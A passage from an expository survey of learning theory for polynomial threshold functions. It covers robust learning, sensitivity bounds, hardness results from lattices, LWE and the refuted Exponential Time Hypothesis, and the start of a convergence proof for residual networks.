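Agnostic learning allows wrong labels but assumes that the inputs are clean. In the bounded contamination model, an adversary looks at the whole sample and replaces a fraction η of the examples, both inputs and labels. A function that fits the corrupted sample as well as possible is wrong on at most a fraction η of it. All of these mistakes may fall on clean examples, and the function may also be wrong on every clean example that the adversary removed, so its error can reach 2η.

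A learner that outputs a fixed function cannot always avoid error 2η. Suppose one input has probability 2η, and the adversary replaces half of its occurrences with copies that have the opposite label. The sample then looks the same whichever label is true, so a fixed guess may be wrong, which gives error 2η. A predictor that chooses the label of this input by a fair coin toss has error η in both cases.

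Blanc proved in 2026 that randomised predictors achieve error η + ε for every class of finite VC dimension, but did not give an efficient algorithm. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues gave one in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026). For each candidate function c, their learner uses the sample and a set of clean unlabelled inputs to estimate how much of the sample the adversary must have changed if c is the true function. It then looks for a predictor whose disagreement with each candidate is at most that candidate's estimate plus ε. The true function is one of the candidates, and the adversary changed at most a fraction η of the sample, so the predictor's error is at most η + ε.

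The algorithm finds the predictor in rounds. In each round it takes a weighted majority vote of the candidates, then moves weight towards those that disagreed with the vote by more than their allowance. A standard guarantee from online optimisation bounds the average excess over the allowance for every candidate, including the unknown true one. The final predictor answers with the vote of a random round.

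If low-degree polynomials approximate the class, the learner does not need to search the class. For degree-d PTFs under normal inputs, it takes time n to the power d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, the same as ordinary regression. With 5% of the data corrupted, the error bound is 5% + ε, compared with 10% + ε from earlier efficient algorithms. Klivans and colleagues list the PTF result only for normal inputs. Their method also works on uniformly random bits for classes with low noise sensitivity, so the noise sensitivity bound 8d√δ should extend the result to PTFs on bits.

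### Random restrictions

A random restriction fixes most variables of a function to random values and leaves each one free with a small probability r. PTFs usually become almost constant under it. Valentine Kabanets, Daniel Kane and Zhenjian Lu proved in 2017 that, for r and δ up to 1/16, the restricted function fails to be constant on all but a fraction δ of its inputs with probability at most

(√r + δ) · (log(1/r) · log(1/δ))^K,

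where K depends only on the degree d and is of order d².

Majority shows where √r comes from. With 101 bits and r = 0.01, about one bit stays free. That bit can decide the result only if the other 100 bits tie, which happens with probability 8%. Paul Erdős's theorem extends this to other weights: a sum of n random signs with nonzero weights takes any particular value with probability at most about 0.8/√n. The polynomial version is the main result of the paper in which Grebennikov set out the rank argument. If a degree-d polynomial on the cube has m top-degree monomials, no two of which share a variable, it is zero with probability at most C·2ᵈ√d/√m, for an absolute constant C. Earlier bounds had extra powers of log m. It follows that, for large n, a polynomial of degree at most c·log₂ n, with c below ½, equals parity on at most half of all inputs.

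Chang and colleagues use the restriction lemma to bound the probability that a PTF has sensitivity m or more at a random input, as well as its average sensitivity. At an input with sensitivity at least m, leaving each bit free with probability 1/m keeps at least one sensitive bit free with probability at least 1 − 1/e. But by the lemma, the restricted function is almost constant except with probability about 1/√m, and an almost constant function has few sensitive inputs. So the fraction of inputs with sensitivity at least m is at most about 1/√m, up to powers of log m. *Small moments of the sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2026) shows that the average of the sensitivity raised to a fixed power grows at most like a power of log n for exponents up to 1/2, and at most like a power of n for larger exponents.

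Chang and colleagues call the average square root of the sensitivity the Boolean surface area, and prove that the noise sensitivity NS_δ(f) is at most √(δ/2) times this average. For majority on 101 bits, the average is 1.13, so the bound at δ = 0.01 is 8.0%, compared with a true value of 5.4%. The general bound 8d√δ gives 80%, which is too large to be useful. The surface-area bound can therefore justify a much lower regression degree for a function whose Boolean surface area is small.

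### Lower bounds on network size

Average sensitivity gives a simple lower bound on network size. If only the first layer reads the inputs, the output can change only when some unit in that layer changes, so the network's average sensitivity is at most the sum of those units' average sensitivities. Each sign unit contributes at most about 0.8√n. Parity has average sensitivity n, so a sign network that computes it needs at least about 1.25√n first-layer units, whatever its depth. For 100 bits, the bound is 13 units, while the obvious network, with one unit for each possible threshold on the number of ones, uses 100. If the units are PTFs of degree d, the new theorem gives a lower bound of √n/(8d) units, which is 63 quadratic units for a million bits.

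Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams went further in 2016 by using restrictions. Their hard function, due to Alexander Andreev, takes n input bits. The first N = n/2 bits are the truth table of a function g on log₂ N bits. The other half is divided into log₂ N groups, whose parities form the address at which to look up g. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of s sign units computes this function.

1. Fix the table g. In the second half, leave one random bit free in each group and fix the others at random. The network must still compute g, up to negating some of the inputs.
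2. A sign unit remains undecided with probability about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. All other units become constants, which the output unit can absorb. If s is n^(3/2) divided by a suitable power of log n, fewer than n/log² n units survive, up to a constant.
3. Each survivor is a halfspace on log₂ N bits, and at most (log₂ N)² bits are enough to specify it. With a small enough constant in s, describing the whole restricted network takes fewer than N bits.
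4. There are 2ᴺ possible tables, so some g has no such description. For that g the network fails.

The bounds are of order n^(3/2)/log³ n for the number of units and n^(5/2)/log^(7/2) n for the number of wires, the connections with nonzero weight. They hold, with smaller constants, even for networks that are correct on only slightly more than half of all inputs. With base-2 logarithms and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound on units is 32 for inputs of 1000 bits and about 126,000 for inputs of a million bits. By the counting argument, most functions on just 100 bits need more than 10²⁶ units in a network of this depth.

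Kabanets, Kane and Lu extended the method to units that are PTFs of degree d. They showed that some function computable in polynomial time needs at least n^(3/2+1/d) / (log n)^O(d²) wires in a depth-two network of these units. The exponent of n is 2.5 for sign units, 2 for quadratic units and 1.6 at degree 10. For greater constant depths, they proved only that the number of wires must grow slightly faster than n.

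This argument cannot give an exponent above 3/2. Majority stays undecided with probability about 1/√n when only a few of its bits are free, so no restriction lemma that covers all sign units can eliminate a larger fraction of them. The input can hold a table of only about n bits, so the contradiction in step 4 requires that fewer than about n units survive. Together, these limits allow a bound of about n times √n. Andreev's function also cannot give a superlinear bound for networks with two hidden layers, because depth-three networks can compute it with a number of majority units proportional to n.

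## Hardness proofs and the assumptions behind them

The feature expansion learns PTFs of degree K in time n^O(K), and nobody knows a much faster method that works for every distribution. Nobody can yet prove that none exists, either. If P equalled NP, a learner could always find a small circuit that fits its sample in polynomial time, so every class of small circuits would be learnable, whatever its threshold degree. A hardness proof therefore either covers only some algorithms or relies on an unproved assumption. One of the most widely used assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026, which left some learning bounds without a proof.

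### Statistical queries

A statistical query algorithm submits a function h(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of h over the distribution, with an error of up to τ. It has no access to individual examples. Simulating one answer takes about 1/τ² examples. Polynomial regression fits this model, and so does gradient descent on large batches, because a gradient is an average over examples.

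Parities show how limited the statistical query model is. When y is 1 or −1, any query can be written as h₀(x) + y·h₁(x), and only the average of h₁(x)f(x) depends on the target f. If f is a parity and the inputs are uniformly random bits, this average is a Fourier coefficient of h₁. The squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities have a coefficient larger than τ in absolute value. For all other parities, the answer can be the same as if the labels were coin flips. There are 1.7 × 10¹³ parities of 10 bits out of 100. With τ = 0.001, which takes about a million examples per query, each query rules out at most a million parities, so the search can take 17 million queries. In general it takes about C(n,K)·τ² queries, and since parities of K bits are (K,1)-PTFs, statistical query learners need time n^Ω(K) for PTFs of degree K.

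The statistical query lower bound for parities needs no assumption, but Gaussian elimination, which works on individual examples, learns the same parities in polynomial time. A statistical query bound is therefore evidence that a problem is hard for algorithms in general only if nobody has found an efficient algorithm that uses individual examples in a similar way.

For other classes, the parities' zero correlation is more than the argument needs. If the correlation between any two functions in a collection is at most γ, one query rules out at most 1/(τ² − γ) of them. Small ReLU networks can form such a collection. Take an even number k and 2k unit vectors vᵢ in the plane, at angles πi/k, and let

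f(x) = Σ (−1)ⁱ max(0, x·vᵢ).

For k = 2, f is |x₁| − |x₂|. Rotating the plane by π/k flips the sign of f, so along any circle around the origin, sign(f) contains only waves with k, 3k, 5k, … periods. A polynomial of degree j contains only waves with at most j periods. Under normally distributed inputs, sign(f) therefore has zero correlation with every polynomial of degree below k. But sign(f) is itself a PTF of degree k. For k = 2 it is sign(x₁² − x₂²), and in general it is the sign of the real part of (x₁ + ix₂)ᵏ, reversed when k is a multiple of 4.

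Suppose the target function depends only on the input's projection onto a random plane in n dimensions. Two random planes overlap by only about 1/√n, and the correlation between their functions is roughly the k-th power of the overlap. A statistical query learner therefore needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of n or answers so accurate that simulating a single answer takes n^Ω(k) examples. So even with normally distributed inputs and correct labels, such a learner cannot do much better than the feature expansion.

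Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane, Vasilis Kontonis and Nikos Zarifis used networks like these in 2020. If the labels are the network's real-valued outputs instead of their signs, their argument covers only queries that average y·h(x), the kind that gradient descent uses on the squared error. Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka removed this restriction in 2022 for networks with two hidden layers.

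Even low-degree PTFs are hard to learn when the labels are arbitrary. Diakonikolas, Kane, Pittas and Zarifis proved this in 2021, using the kind of duality argument that gives lower bounds on threshold degree.

1. Suppose that every polynomial of degree at most k differs from a PTF f by at least 2ε on average under normal inputs. Then there is a function g with values between −1 and 1 that has zero correlation with all those polynomials and correlation at least 2ε with f.
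2. Draw each label at random so that its average at x is g(Ux), where U projects x onto a few hidden directions. The function f(Ux) then errs on at most a fraction ½ − ε of the inputs.
3. To an algorithm that can detect only low-degree correlations, the labels look like coin flips. An agnostic learner with accuracy better than ε would have to tell them apart from coin flips.

A statistical query learner needs n^Ω(d²/ε²) examples or exponentially many queries to learn a degree-d PTF with d sign changes close to the origin. Polynomial regression matches this bound up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For a halfspace (d = 1) with ε = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of 100.

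A weaker goal requires less computation. In the smoothed version, the learner competes with the best halfspace's error after each input bit is randomly flipped with probability σ. For uniformly random bits, *A Near-optimal SQ Lower Bound for Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Boolean Halfspaces* (2026) gives an exponent of order log(1/ε)/σ for polynomial regression and a statistical query lower bound with an exponent of order log(1 + σ/ε²)/σ. The two exponents agree up to a constant factor when ε is much smaller than √σ. For ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the polynomial regression exponent is about 46, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for 1/ε².

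### Decryption as a learning problem

A secure public-key cipher gives a learning problem that is hard for every kind of algorithm. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt random bits and so produce labelled examples. The ciphertext is the input, the bit is the label, and the target function is decryption with the secret key. A learner that predicts the labels of fresh ciphertexts would break the cipher, whatever form its hypothesis took. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant introduced this argument in the late 1980s. It applies to any class that contains the decryption function of a cipher believed to be secure, so the main task is to find such ciphers that are simple to decrypt.

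In 2009, Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved that, for any fixed c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm learns ANDs of n^c halfspaces on n bits if it is hard to find short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Such an AND is a sign network with one hidden layer. Their proof uses ciphers whose security rests on this assumption. To decrypt, one computes a weighted sum s of the ciphertext's bits and checks whether it is close to a whole number. The sum is more than r away from every whole number when (s − i)² > r² for every relevant whole number i. Each of these conditions is a PTF of degree 2, and the feature expansion turns it into a halfspace.

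Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, reduced the number of halfspaces needed for hardness to anything that grows faster than log log n. He relies on a stronger assumption, that approximating lattice problems to within polynomial factors takes exponential time even on a quantum computer. The proof uses the parallel pancakes distribution, which looks normal in every direction except a hidden one, along which the points concentrate in thin parallel layers. Tiegel also proved, with no assumption, that statistical query algorithms with polynomial accuracy cannot learn intersections of any growing number of halfspaces.

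No comparable hardness result is known for two halfspaces. The feature expansion takes exponential time on them because their threshold degree can be proportional to n. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gave the first faster algorithm for arbitrary weights and distributions, which learns any Boolean function of k halfspaces in time 2^(√n · (log n)^O(k)). The time needed for two halfspaces could be anywhere between polynomial and this bound.

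### Juntas from learning with errors

The strongest result for low-degree PTFs uses a cipher based on learning with errors (LWE). An LWE instance has a secret vector s of n integers modulo q and many pairs (a, b), where a is a random vector and b = a·s + e modulo q for a small random error e. The task is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which b is also random. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would solve it. Gal Vardi's theorem in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* assumes that no algorithm with running time 2^o(n) can distinguish the two kinds of pairs when q = n² and the errors have size about √n.

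The reduction starts from Oded Regev's encryption scheme, whose public key is a list of LWE pairs.

1. To encrypt a bit, add up a random subset of the pairs, which gives a vector u and a number w, and add q/2 (rounded down) to w if the bit is 1. The secret's holder computes w − u·s modulo q. The result is near 0 for the bit 0 and near q/2 for the bit 1, because the errors in the subset add up to much less than q/4.
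2. Computing u·s involves every coordinate of u, so decryption is not yet a junta. Split u into J blocks of t coordinates, and replace each block by a table of its products with all qᵗ possible secret blocks. Decryption now reads one entry from each table, at a position that depends only on the secret.
3. Round w and the table entries. The gap between 0 and q/2 leaves room for small errors, so about log J bits per entry are enough. Decryption then depends on about J log J bits in total.
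4. Give a learner for juntas many encryptions of random bits in this form, and test its hypothesis on a fresh encryption. If the public key consists of real LWE pairs, the hypothesis usually recovers the bit. If the key is random, the ciphertext carries almost no information about the bit, and the hypothesis is right about half the time. The difference is at least 0.3, so the learner solves LWE.

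For example, let q = 11, u = (3, 7) and s = (2, 5), with blocks of one coordinate. The table for 3 is 0, 3, 6, 9, 1, …, with 6 at position 2. The table for 7 is 0, 7, 3, 10, 6, 2, …, with 2 at position 5. These entries sum to 8, which is u·s modulo 11. Another ciphertext has different tables, but decryption still reads positions 2 and 5.

Longer blocks reduce the number of bits read but greatly enlarge the input. When n = 1024, q is about a million. Before rounding, blocks of length 1 then give inputs of 2 × 10¹⁰ bits, of which decryption reads 20,500. Blocks of length 2 halve the number of bits read but make the input about 500,000 times longer. In general, if the input has N bits, decryption reads about J log J of them, where J is of order n log n / log N. Vardi chooses N large enough to make the junta small, but keeps N at 2^o(n) so that a polynomial-time learner would solve LWE in time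 2^o(n).

The theorem has two parts, with logarithms to base 2. No polynomial-time algorithm learns κ-juntas on N bits if κ grows faster than log log N · log log log N. If κ also grows smoothly and no faster than log N, no algorithm learns them in time

N^o(κ/(log κ · log log N)).

Trying every set of κ bits takes time N^O(κ), so the exponents in the lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of log κ · log log N.

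The same bounds hold for PTFs of degree κ, because every κ-junta is a (κ,1)-PTF. The junta's polynomial has at most 2^κ monomials, so at most N when κ = log₂ N. So for general distributions, neither sparsity nor small coefficients can make PTFs of slowly growing degree easy to learn. For constant degree, feature expansion runs in polynomial time, and the theorem does not apply.

The missing constants and the extra factor make the bound weak at practical sizes. For N = 2²⁰, about a million bits, and κ = 20, the exponent κ/(log κ · log log N) is about 1.07, so the bound rules out almost nothing. For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and κ = 1000, it is about 10, while trying every set gives an exponent of order 1000.

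The hardness also covers sign networks with one hidden layer of up to 2^κ units, where each hidden unit reads at most κ inputs with weights of 0 or 1 and the output unit computes the AND of the hidden units. This does not contradict the polynomial-time guarantees for networks with a constant margin, because inputs of N bits can have length √N, and after scaling them to length 1, each unit's margin can be as small as 1/(2√(κN)). The hard distribution consists of lookup tables, so the theorem leaves open whether juntas are hard to learn from uniformly random bits.

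### Random formulas and local generators

Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz used a different assumption, about refuting random K-SAT formulas, in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014). A random K-SAT formula is an AND of m randomly chosen clauses, each an OR of K literals on n variables. With enough clauses, it almost certainly has no solution. For K = 3, a given assignment satisfies all clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ, so the expected number of solutions, 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ, goes to zero as n grows if m is above 5.2n. A refutation algorithm must certify that a formula has no solution for most random formulas, and must never do so for a formula that has one.

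The assumption is that for every constant d there is a K for which no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random K-SAT formulas with n variables and n^d clauses. The evidence cited for it is a theorem that the Lasserre hierarchy, a strong family of relaxations, fails to refute formulas with slightly fewer than n^(K/2) clauses.

The reduction from refutation to learning turns clauses into labelled examples. If the formula has a solution, some function in the class fits all the examples. If the formula is random, the labels are close to coin flips, which no learner can predict. A learner's performance on fresh examples therefore distinguishes the two cases. A polynomial-time learner can use any polynomial number of examples, so the proof must assume that random formulas stay hard to refute with any polynomial number of clauses.

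Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNFs whose number of terms grows faster than log n. That lower bound is far below the running time of the best known algorithm, which is 2^(n^(1/3)) up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. *On Learning vs. Refutation* points out that even the strongest plausible version of the assumption gives only a quasipolynomial lower bound, meaning n raised to a polynomial in log n. It also shows that learning DNFs is at least as hard as a different refutation problem, in which the labels of the examples are random bits, so an exponential lower bound for that problem would also hold for learning DNFs.

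In 2021, Daniely and Vardi replaced random formulas with local pseudorandom generators. Such a generator stretches a random seed of n bits to nˢ bits for some s > 1. Each output bit is the value of a fixed function P on k seed bits, where k is a constant, and the positions of those k bits are public. They assumed that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the output from random bits.

The input is the choice of positions, the label is the output bit, and the secret seed defines the target. Each of the k positions is encoded as a block of n bits with a single 1. The target is then a DNF with at most 2ᵏ terms, one for each pattern that P accepts. Each term is an AND of negated input bits that checks that no block points to a seed bit with the wrong value for its pattern. One well-studied choice of P adds three bits and the product of two others modulo 2. It accepts 16 of the 32 patterns, so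 a seed of 1000 bits gives a DNF with 16 terms on 5000 bits.

If generators exist with every polynomial stretch, no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNFs whose number of terms grows with n, however slowly. For DNFs with s terms, a large gap remains between the lower bound and the running time of the feature expansion. A function P of k bits gives up to 2ᵏ terms, and the stretch can be at most about n to a power proportional to k, so this method gives lower bounds of n to a power of order log s. The feature expansion takes time n to a power of order s.

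If a class of DNFs is hard to learn, so is any class of networks that can compute those DNFs. An AND of t literals equals max(0, T − t + 1), where T is the number of true literals, so a DNF with s terms is a threshold on a sum of s ReLUs. A sign unit can also compute the AND, as can a sigmoid with weights large enough to make it nearly a step. Livni and colleagues had already used earlier hardness results to separate networks by activation. In the table, a unit's weight sum is the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

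| Activation | Polynomial-time learning known for | Evidence of hardness for |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | fixed depth and constant margin | one hidden layer, any growing number of units |
| ReLU | fixed depth, bounded weights, constant error | one hidden layer, any growing number of units, large weights |
| Sigmoid | one hidden layer, constant weight sums | one hidden layer, any growing number of units, large weights |
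| Square | any fixed depth | networks whose depth grows with n |

Hardness proofs based on DNFs do not apply to fixed-depth networks of squaring units, because these networks compute polynomials of fixed degree, which cannot represent DNFs with long terms. Daniely and Vardi also showed that shallow ReLU networks are hard to learn from normally distributed inputs, so a well-behaved distribution does not make every small network easy to learn.

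### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, deciding whether a 3-SAT formula on n variables has a solution takes time at least 2^(cn). On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic released another independently. Lance Fortnow gives the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed k, the algorithm solves k-SAT formulas with n variables and m clauses, and even counts their solutions, in time

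(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent divided by n goes to zero, so the time is eventually below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis implies ETH, so it is false too. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof in November.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate one version of the algorithm with the formula (a or b) and (b or c), which has five solutions. They write each clause as a polynomial that is 1 when the clause is true and 0 otherwise, replace b in the second clause with (1 − T)b + Tc, and sum the product of the two polynomials over all eight assignments. The sum is 5 − 2T, which equals the number of solutions at T = 0. At T = 1 the second clause no longer contains b, so the formula splits into two independent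 parts with 3 and 1 solutions. The sum at T = 1 is therefore 3, and this value and the slope there, −2, give the value 5 at T = 0. For large formulas, the algorithm uses several values of T at which the formula nearly splits into small parts.

The speed-up is only asymptotic. Dias and Lima calculated that if the constant hidden in the exponent were 3, the bound would improve on trying all assignments only for more than about 10¹²⁶ variables. With the constants they extracted from the proof, the threshold for random 3-SAT formulas is a number of variables that takes more than 5 × 10¹¹ binary digits to write down.

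The Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, is still open. It says that no algorithm solves CNF-SAT, where clauses may have any length, in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. The new algorithms do not refute it because they do not reduce the exponent by a fixed power of L. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0.

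They also showed how to convert older lower bounds based on ETH into bounds based on the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses in total into a problem of size N ≤ s^(b+o(1)), where b is a constant. ETH excludes running times of roughly 2^(N^(1/b)), and the Satisfiability Hypothesis excludes 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) for every fixed ε > 0. The conversion loses logarithmic factors in the exponent.

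Xiaoyu Li examined the consequences for learning in *What does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mean for learning theory?*, posted on 29 October 2026. According to Brunner and colleagues, Li proposes a family of hypotheses that track logarithmic factors. For a constant c, the hypothesis is that no randomised algorithm solves CNF-SAT in time 2^(L/(log L)^c). The new algorithms refute it for c below ½, and it is open for larger c.

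### Which learning bounds survive

For halfspaces with a margin, the conversion weakens the lower bound only slightly. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) studies agnostic learners that must output a halfspace whose error is at most a constant multiple of that of the best halfspace with margin γ, plus ε. The paper's algorithm takes time 2 to the power 1/γ², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent and a polynomial factor in the dimension and 1/ε. Under ETH, the exponent must be at least (1/γ)^(2−o(1)), a bound that already ignores subpolynomial factors. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis also holds for randomised algorithms, the conversion with N = 1/γ² and b = 1 keeps the exponent (1/γ)^(2−δ) for every fixed δ > 0. For γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this exponent is about 6300 instead of 10,000. Improper learners, which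 need not output a halfspace, can be much faster. The exponent in the kernel method of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues grows like 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors.

*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) and some other related work started from the stronger Gap-ETH. Gap-ETH states that even telling satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses takes exponential time. Any algorithm that decides 3-SAT also distinguishes these two cases, so Gap-ETH is false as well. Brunner and colleagues showed that, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the gap problem still requires time 2^(m^(1−ε)) for m clauses. Learning bounds whose reductions enlarge the formula only by a constant factor therefore lose at most an arbitrarily small power in the exponent.

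The best known algorithm for properly learning decision trees with s leaves on n bits takes time n^O(log s). Assuming ETH for randomised algorithms, Koch, Strassle and Tan showed in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022) that time n^(log log s), up to smaller factors in the exponent, is not enough. Bshouty notes in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (2023) that the same bound holds for DNFs.

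Assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis does not repair that proof. The proof uses the problem of covering a set with k of N given subsets, where k is only about log log N. To encode a formula on v variables as a covering problem, we split the variables into k groups and list all settings of each group, so N is about 2^(v/k) and k is about log v. A covering algorithm that saves even a large part of the exponent k then gives a SAT algorithm that saves only a logarithmic factor in v, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

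Vardi's theorem gives a stronger bound than the lost one, under a different assumption. Every κ-junta can be written as a decision tree with at most 2^κ leaves. Under the LWE assumption, no algorithm learns trees with N leaves on N bits in time N^o(log N/(log log N)²). This bound applies to all learners, including proper ones.

The weaker statement that polynomial time is not enough also has separate support. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) connects the task to finding the nearest codeword in an error-correcting code. The paper's weakest premise, W[1] ≠ FPT, is that no algorithm finds a clique of k vertices in an n-vertex graph in time F(k)·n^c, for any computable F and constant c. ETH implies this premise, so the refutation of ETH removes one reason to believe it but does not contradict it. However, Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under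 FPT ≠ W[1]* explains that the refutation settles the corresponding question for M[1], a subclass of W[1] defined through small 3-SAT instances.

The hardness results based on LWE don't cover learners that can choose inputs and ask for their labels. These learners can learn juntas of log n bits in polynomial time. Finding a decision tree nearly as small as possible remains hard even with such queries, and the proof does not assume ETH. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* shows that the task is NP-hard even if the learner's tree may be larger than the smallest by any constant factor.

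*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) gives three versions of a tradeoff between examples and running time, and only the first still stands. The paper constructs classes that an exponential-time algorithm learns from O(1/ε) examples, however large n is. The first version shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them even from O(log n) examples if NP ≠ RP, meaning that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. The second excluded learners that use fewer than δn examples and time 2^(δn), for some constant δ, but it relied on randomised ETH, which is false. The third assumed that some problem solvable in nondeterministic time T needs randomised time 2^Ω(T). Fortnow reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that this assumption is false too, because the new algorithm simulates nondeterministic time T on a multitape Turing machine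 in deterministic time 2^O(T (log log T)³/√log T).

### Why the lattice and random-formula assumptions still stand

The assumptions about random formulas and local generators exclude only polynomial-time algorithms. The new SAT algorithm can refute a random K-SAT formula by counting its solutions, but it takes far more than polynomial time. It can also find the seed of a local generator in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), because each output bit gives a constant number of short clauses on the n seed bits, without extra variables. This rules out local generators that resist all attacks of time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, but proving that DNFs with a growing number of terms are hard to learn does not require such strong generators.

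For LWE, reducing to SAT and running the new algorithm would be slower than existing lattice attacks, which take only 2^O(n) time. The secret consists of n numbers modulo n², which take 2n log n bits. Even if a formula needed no variables beyond those bits, the algorithm's exponent would be of order n√log n · log log n, and a direct encoding needs many more variables for the modular arithmetic. Fortnow makes the same point about other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, where the reductions to 3-SAT add too many variables.

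Like ETH, the LWE assumption behind the junta bound excludes every running time of 2^o(n), so Vardi also proved a version that assumes only that no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^O(n^β), for one fixed β between ½ and 1. With β = ⅔, polynomial-time learning is impossible for κ-juntas, and hence for PTFs of degree κ, once κ is of order √log N · (log log N)². Ignoring constants, this is smaller than log N only when N exceeds 2^65,536. For decision trees with N leaves, the excluded running time falls from almost N^(log N) to about N^((log N)^(1/3)), up to factors of log log N in the exponent, which is still superpolynomial.

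## Convergence proofs for gradient training on polynomial threshold targets

Gradient training of a wide enough network learns PTFs of constant degree, as the feature expansion does. For targets of higher degree, the hardness results rule out a general guarantee, so a convergence proof needs extra information about the target's intermediate steps. This information comes from additional labels in a theorem Daniely proved in January 2026, and from the data or the target itself in other recent proofs.

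### Training close to the starting weights

The earlier proofs keep the weights near their random starting values. In a very wide network, no single weight has to move far, and over short distances the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. Training then fits a linear function of features set by the starting weights, and the inner products of these features approximate a fixed kernel. *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (2017) proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, learns whatever such a kernel can learn, for networks with between 2 and log n layers. This includes polynomials of constant degree with polynomially bounded coefficients. Under a loss that is zero wherever p(x)f(x) ≥ 1, the polynomial p that defines a (K,M)-PTF f has zero loss, so these networks learn (K,M)-PTFs for constant K.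 *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (2019) showed that about C²/ε² parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to learn a function of norm C in the kernel's space with error parameter ε.

The resources a fixed kernel needs to learn a target depend on the target's full degree, even if the target is built from simple steps. For example, the parity of 1024 bits has degree 1024, although it can be computed in ten rounds of multiplying pairs.

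### Labels that depend on earlier labels

Daniely's theorem covers such targets when the training data contain the intermediate results. Each input x in [−1,1]ᵈ comes with n labels, all of them 1 or −1. The labels have a hierarchy of complexity (r, K, M) if there are nested sets L₁ ⊆ L₂ ⊆ … ⊆ L_r, the last containing all n labels, such that

- every label in L₁ is a (K,M)-PTF of the input, and
- every label in Lᵢ, for i ≥ 2, is a (K,M)-PTF of the labels in Lᵢ₋₁.

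The learner knows r, K and M but not which labels belong to which level. In the parity example, the first level contains the 512 products of neighbouring pairs of bits, the second contains the products of four bits, and the tenth contains the parity of all 1024 bits. There are 1023 labels, with K = 2 and M = 1. For images, labels such as "curved line" might be on a low level and "leaf" on a higher one.

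Any Boolean circuit also gives a hierarchy. If every gate has two inputs and its value is a label, each label depends on two earlier ones, so again K = 2 and M = 1. The number of levels can then be polynomial in the size of the input. According to Daniely, circuits of logarithmic depth can compute all the models that earlier proofs for gradient training covered. With these labels, even the decryption functions from the hardness proofs become learnable. This doesn't break the ciphers, because the learner needs every gate's value for every training example, and an attacker doesn't have those values.

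### The network and its training

The network keeps a list of n scores, one for each label. The first layer computes the scores s from the input, and every later layer adds a correction:

s ← s + Aσ(Ws + b).

A network whose layers each add to their input in this way is a residual network. W and b are fixed weights drawn from a normal distribution, and σ is a bounded activation with bounded slope, such as the sigmoid. The theorem doesn't cover the ReLU, which is unbounded. Training adjusts only A, which starts at zero, so layers not yet trained leave the scores unchanged. In Daniely's version, the hidden values are a rotated copy of the scores, and an orthogonal matrix at the output rotates them back. This makes no difference, because rotating random normal weights gives random normal weights.

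Training minimises the loss over each layer's matrix A in turn. The scores are linear in A and the loss is convex, so each step is a convex problem with no bad local minima. In effect, each layer is a linear classifier on random features of the current scores.

The loss depends on two numbers, B and ξ, that describe the polynomials in the hierarchy. On the true labels, p(s)f must lie between 1 and B, and for the levels above the first this must remain true when each label moves by up to ξ. Let z be a score multiplied by the true label, so that z is positive when the sign is right. For m examples the loss is

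max(0, 1 − 2Bz) + (1/4m) · max(0, 1 − z/(1 − ξ/2))

for z between 0 and 1, and infinite for every other z. The first term vanishes once z reaches 1/(2B), which only takes the right sign and a modest size. The second term is far weaker but doesn't vanish until z is within ξ/2 of 1. The infinite values rule out wrong signs on the training examples. A label that no layer can predict yet may keep the score 0, where the loss is finite.

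### Sharpening the scores

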